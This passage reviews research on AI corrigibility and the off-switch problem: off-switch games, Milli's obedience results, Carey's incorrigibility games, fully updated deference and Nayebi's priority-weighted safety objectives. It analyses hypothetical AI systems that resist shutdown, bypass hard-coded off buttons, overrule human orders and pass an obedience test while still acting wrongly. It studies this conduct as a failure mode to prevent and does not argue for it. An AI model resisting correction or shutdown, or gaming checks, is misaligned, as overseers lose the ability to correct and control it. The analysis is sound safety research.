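A wrong behavioural model can have the same effect. If the robot with a standard deviation of 2 thinks that the human errs 25% of the time, when the real figure is 5%, it values waiting at 0.95 instead of 1.31. It therefore acts, although its uncertainty about U is unchanged. Distrust is sometimes appropriate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a 2025 result that private information can lead even systems with the right aims to resist shutdown.

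A designer who tries to prevent overconfidence by making a robot less certain than its evidence warrants may also make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that received a noisy signal of a customer's preference. It produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but reduced the value it produced, especially when it had more actions to choose from. The off-switch argument therefore requires accurate uncertainty, which a misspecified learner doesn't have.

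### When a robot should follow orders

The off-switch game takes the robot's uncertainty as given. Milli and colleagues studied a robot that forms its beliefs from the orders it receives. At each step, a human orders an action, and the robot either obeys or does something else. Milli and colleagues measured obedience (the probability that the robot follows an order) and the autonomy advantage (the extra reward it earns compared with always obeying).

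A robot can do better for a person than her orders would only by sometimes disobeying them. If she is noisily rational and the robot's model is correct, the robot's best policy is to infer her values and act on their posterior mean. It then does at least as well on average as an obedient robot at every step. As it learns, it comes to obey only the orders that are best for her. The less reliable she is, the more the robot eventually gains from using its own judgement, though it also learns more slowly from her orders.

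These results assume that the robot's model includes everything the human values. Milli and colleagues used simulations with ten actions and ten features to test what happens when it doesn't. They drew the human's weights and the features of each action at random, and set β to 0.5 (2 in the paper's reciprocal notation). The robot used the weights that made the orders so far most probable.

A robot whose model was missing features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, but it still did better than one that always obeyed, and eventually reached the largest possible advantage. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of too many features. A wrong β did not change this robot's actions, because it changed only the scale of the estimated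 weights, but it could change the actions of a robot that used the posterior mean.

The route example shows why missing features cause disobedience. Suppose a car can take roads with speeds of 1, 2 and 3, and the driver orders it to take the middle one because it is quiet. If the car records only speed, no weight can make the middle road best, because a positive weight favours the fastest road and a negative weight favours the slowest. The car will therefore disobey her first order. If it also recorded how quiet each road is, some combination of weights would explain her choice.

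Milli and colleagues proposed a test for whether a robot's model of human values is missing features. A robot that uses the most probable feature weights should obey its first order whenever some set of weights can explain that order. In the test, the robot obeys the first ten orders regardless of its own estimates, then checks how many it would have obeyed if each had been its first. If the share is not close to 100%, the model is probably missing a feature, so the robot obeys all later orders. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

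The test's result depends on the choices people face. If a driver chooses between only two roads with different speeds, some weight on speed will explain whichever one she picks. The learner that ignored noise had data only on choices of this kind, so it would have passed the test and still overruled her at the junction.

### A sign error that removes the incentive

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed a series of games to show that an ordinary programming error can defeat the off-switch argument. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind that argument, in which a robot tries to maximize a human's reward without knowing what it is.)

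In the first game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The hidden value θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and tells the robot what to do. In 90% of cases the robot works correctly and learns from her order. In the other 10%, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

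A faulty robot thinks that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes that action whatever she says and however uncertain it is about θ. In half of these cases, or 5% of all games, the result is a loss of 50. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average result is

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × (−50) = −1.05

No strategy gives the human a positive expected reward. Adding a shutdown button does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot expects 2 or 54 points if it disobeys and 0 if it obeys.

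Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down on command. The human can now order the safe action first and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky action instead. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

However, the robot knows about the hard-coded rule and may avoid the state in which the button works. Carey examines several versions of this problem:

| Change to the game with hard-coded shutdown | What happens | Can the human expect a positive reward? |
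|---|---|---|
| The robot can bypass the button | A faulty robot bypasses it | No |
| It also gets a large reward for shutting down | Working and faulty robots both shut down | No, the result is 0 |
| Shutting down earns what it expected to gain by continuing, and bypassing has a small cost | A faulty robot accepts shutdown | Yes |
| The same, but bypassing brings a small gain | A faulty robot bypasses the button | No |

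The last two rows differ only slightly in the robot's incentives but have opposite outcomes. Carey suggests that a robot might make a small gain if, for example, it could reuse the button's parts. The probabilities and payoffs are invented, so the games show that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

Carey also criticizes the test proposed by Milli and colleagues. Suppose a robot's software treats two different actions as the same one, and the robot always performs the worse of the two. When the human orders the better action, the robot records the label that both actions share, so its prediction of her order appears perfect. It passes the test and then performs the worse action indefinitely. If the better action was to shut down, the robot would never obey an order to do so.

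These failures don't contradict the earlier theorems, which assume the robot has the correct posterior. But an off switch is meant for cases where other safeguards have failed. Carey therefore argues that the switch should depend on as little of the system as possible, ideally a small module whose code engineers can verify. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove this module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the system's reward function or prior is wrong.

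### When there is nothing left to learn

The fourth premise of the off-switch argument is that the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, consult them, and then decide what to do. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a broader objection. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the Arbital article as a response by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's research organization, to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which favours the uncertainty approach.

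In Arbital's example, an AI system considers three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, equally likely and believes that people know which is correct. When it starts to act on U₁, its programmers move towards the shutdown button. The system concludes that U₁ is wrong and assigns 50% probability to each of U₂ and U₃. It could then pursue a compromise between them or shut down and leave people to pursue the right one. It prefers to shut down if people would do better on average than the compromise, even if they are less capable than the system.

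But the system could also avoid being shut down, learn which function is correct by observing people, and then pursue that function itself. Suppose the compromise would achieve 0.4 on average, people acting alone 0.7, and the system 0.9 once it knew the correct function. Shutting down is better than pursuing the compromise, but resisting shutdown and learning first is better than either. A system that expects to become certain later may therefore resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

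A designer might try to prevent this by making the uncertainty impossible to resolve, but Arbital argues that this undermines the reason to defer. The system can learn about the correct function by observing people, unless their behaviour carries no information about it, in which case their decision to press the button carries none either. Once the system has learned all it can, it averages over any remaining uncertainty and acts as if it had a single fixed utility function. Ramachandran and Amir's proof that Bayesian learners should act on the average reward function has the same implication.

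If the fixed function differs from what people want, the system has the same incentive to resist correction as one that had the wrong goal from the start. It also has an incentive to stop programmers from changing the assumptions by which it learns, since those determine which function it ends up with. Designers who make a system uncertain about values therefore still have to write a learning procedure that would reach the right answer with unlimited data.

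Misspecification makes the problem arise sooner. Learning everything about human values could take a very long time, but a learner with a small hypothesis space can soon have little uncertainty left. The learner that ignored noise reached that point after 400 trips.

### Replies to the objection

One reply is that a learner doesn't need an override if it reaches the right answer. When a driver presses cancel by mistake, she is better off if a system that knows her values carries on. Results from Milli and colleagues support this when the model is correct. Arbital also accepts that if designers knew how to specify a learner that would reliably arrive at human values, they could largely leave it to learn them.

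However, the people in charge may be unable to tell whether they have such a learner. A system that believes a person has made a mistake will ignore the button whether or not that belief is correct. Designers want the override because they can't rule out that the system is wrong.

Another reply is that the limit may be far away, since a system that expects to keep learning from people could remain open to correction for a long time. How long depends on whether it recognizes what it doesn't know. A commenter in the online discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* agrees that uncertainty makes a difference only while a system still has something to learn about the utility function, but does not find the problem of fully updated deference very compelling. *The Veto Variable* conjectures that systems in practice usually have settled goals, though it acknowledges rival views.

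*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes one rival view, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that training that rewards deference and penalizes avoiding shutdown may itself produce systems that stay open to correction.

Designers can also widen the prior. In Carey's first game, suppose the faulty robot assigns a 1% probability to its reward function having the wrong sign, and assumes that the human picks at random 1% of the time. Before she gives an order, it values the risky action at about 27. If she orders the safe action, the probability that the sign is wrong rises to about 50% and its estimate of the risky action falls to about −11, so it obeys. A little doubt is enough here because her order would be very unlikely if the sign were right.

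But this works only because the designer thought of sign errors. Carey argues that a system would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Uncertainty about the wrong thing doesn't help. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI system that is certain it should fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is.

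Arbital suggests that a system would need the stranger belief that its own reasoning about values will go wrong even after it accounts for all the evidence, including people's attempts to stop it. The article compares this to Death in Damascus, a decision theory puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that whichever of two cities he chooses will turn out to be the wrong one. Nobody has shown how to build a system that defers because it holds such a belief.

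### Deference as a separate objective

If a system's uncertainty cannot guarantee deference, designers can make deference an aim in its own right. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a system five separate objectives, in order of priority:

1. Wait for human approval (+1 for waiting, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off).
2. Keep the off switch working.
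3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task well.

The system maximizes a weighted sum of the five. The weights must be far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for acting without approval. For example, suppose the value of the task always lies between −1 and 1, and the smallest penalty for an irreversible effect is 0.5. Weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Waiting scores at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, even with the worst possible results on truthfulness, side effects and the task. Acting without approval scores at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3, so the system waits.

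This calculation does not involve the system's confidence about the task. The learner that was wrongly sure that the driver disliked speed would still wait for her decision, because its mistake affects only the fifth objective. The drawback is that it must also wait when it is right and she is mistaken.

Deference alone does not guarantee a good result. In one of Nayebi's examples, acting is worth −2 and shutting down −1, but the human approves everything, so she always gets −2 even though the system is perfectly corrigible. To prove that the human benefits on average, Nayebi also assumes that the human switches the system off whenever her information suggests that shutdown would be better, and that shutting down at the start is not harmful on average.

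The system will usually have to learn its objectives from data, so Nayebi also allows for errors. The probability that it acts without approval, lies or causes an irreversible effect is at most

C × (planning error + 4 × model error)

where C depends on the gaps between the weights. With the weights above, C is 3.2. If both errors are 0.01, on a total score that runs from −29 to 17, the bound is 16%.

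The model error in this formula is the largest error across all situations, although the paper's abstract describes it as an average squared error. The difference matters because a misspecified learner can be accurate on average and badly wrong in an unfamiliar case. Keeping deference separate from the model of the driver's preferences protects against errors in that model, but the system could still misunderstand what she is telling it to do. If it learned what counts as an order to stop, it could fail to recognize one unlike its training examples.

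The guarantee for tasks with many steps requires more restrictive conditions. A system might accept a small penalty for disobedience now in return for larger rewards later. The basic proof rules this out by requiring each step to count for less than a third as much as the one before, or less than a fifth if the smallest penalty for an irreversible effect is 0.5, as in the example above. Most long-term planning gives the future far more weight than that. For systems that plan this way, Nayebi relies on capping the rewards.

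The proof also assumes that nobody tampers with the objectives. Nayebi shows that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary modified system will ever violate the conditions, since such a procedure would solve the halting problem, which is undecidable. Checking for violations over a limited number of steps is feasible.

Designers must still decide whose instructions the system should follow, and when. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) instead makes the requirement depend on the circumstances, because the desirable response to a shutdown request may vary. Under this definition, a car could stop for its owner but not for a toddler, if it can tell which of them pressed the button.
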